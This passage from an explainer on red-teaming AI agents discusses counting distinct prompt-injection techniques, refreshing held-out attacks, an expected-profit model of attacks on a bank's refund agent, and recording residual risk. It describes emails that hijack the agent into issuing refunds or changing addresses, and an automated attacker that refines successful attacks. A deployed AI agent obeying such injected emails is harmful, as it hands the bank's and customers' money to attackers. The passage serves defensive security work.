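More training examples do not necessarily help. Zorz's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes research in which training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack. A large collection may contain one attack repeated thousands of times. Automated attackers could easily produce such a collection because they concentrate on whatever works. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details GPT-Red, an AI that attacks its own models* (2026) explains that GPT-Red discards failed attacks and develops successful ones further. A team should therefore count how many different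 techniques it has found as well as how many attacks succeeded.

Once testers have used a held-out attack to choose between repairs, it is no longer a fair final test, because the chosen repair may have done well against that attack by chance. They need a new held-out attack for the next round.

### Raising the attacker's costs

Bullwinkel and colleagues don't expect any repair to stop every attack. They cite theoretical work showing that if a language model has any chance of producing an output, some long enough prompt will make it do so. Their aim, as is usual in computer security, is to make a successful attack cost much more than the attacker would gain.

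Suppose each attempt costs the attacker c and succeeds with probability p, a success is worth G, and inventing the attack costs F. The expected profit after n attempts is

n(pG − c) − F.

At the bank, G is $200. Retraining lowers p from 0.30 to 0.12, so the expected gain per email falls from $60 to $24. Sending an email costs almost nothing, so the attack remains very profitable. If the attempts are independent, an attacker who sends 20 emails still has about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once.

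The bank can do more by changing the other terms. A $20 limit on automatic refunds would reduce the expected gain to $2.40 per email. Blocking accounts after suspicious messages would raise c, because the attacker would need new accounts. Sending refunds only to the original card would reduce G almost to zero for an outsider.

A high F deters only the first attacker. Once somebody publishes a working attack, others can copy it at little or no cost, so a company needs to defend against known attacks quickly, even those that were hard to invent. For the same reason, it makes sense for OpenAI to search for attacks before criminals find them.

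The calculation works best for criminals who want money. A government or a vandal may attack even at a loss. An attacker's costs are also difficult to measure. Testers can count queries and hours, but automated tools keep making both cheaper. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that laws can raise attackers' costs by requiring better security and punishing attacks.

### Recording the remaining risk

The bank might restrict refunds and install the retrained model, but still let the agent change addresses because customers often use that feature. Its record of the decision should describe the attack that still works, including the latest success rate and the number of trials. It should also name the person who accepted the risk and list the protections that limit the damage, such as a message to the old address whenever the agent changes one.

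The record should include a review date and a list of changes that would trigger an earlier test. A new model, a new tool or a higher refund limit could each make an acceptable weakness serious. The bank should keep the original email attack for these tests, since it worked on an earlier version.

Other organisations may use the same model and have the same weakness. In *CTI4AI*, Nguyen, Morgan and Mittal (2022) describe a prototype they built for sharing such findings. They used ART, one of the libraries behind Counterfit, in an attack that cut an image classifier's accuracy from 90.74% to 44.41%. Their software recorded the result in a format based on one that security teams already use to exchange warnings. The sample record identifies the model and the attack, and rates the attack as easy enough for one person to carry out.
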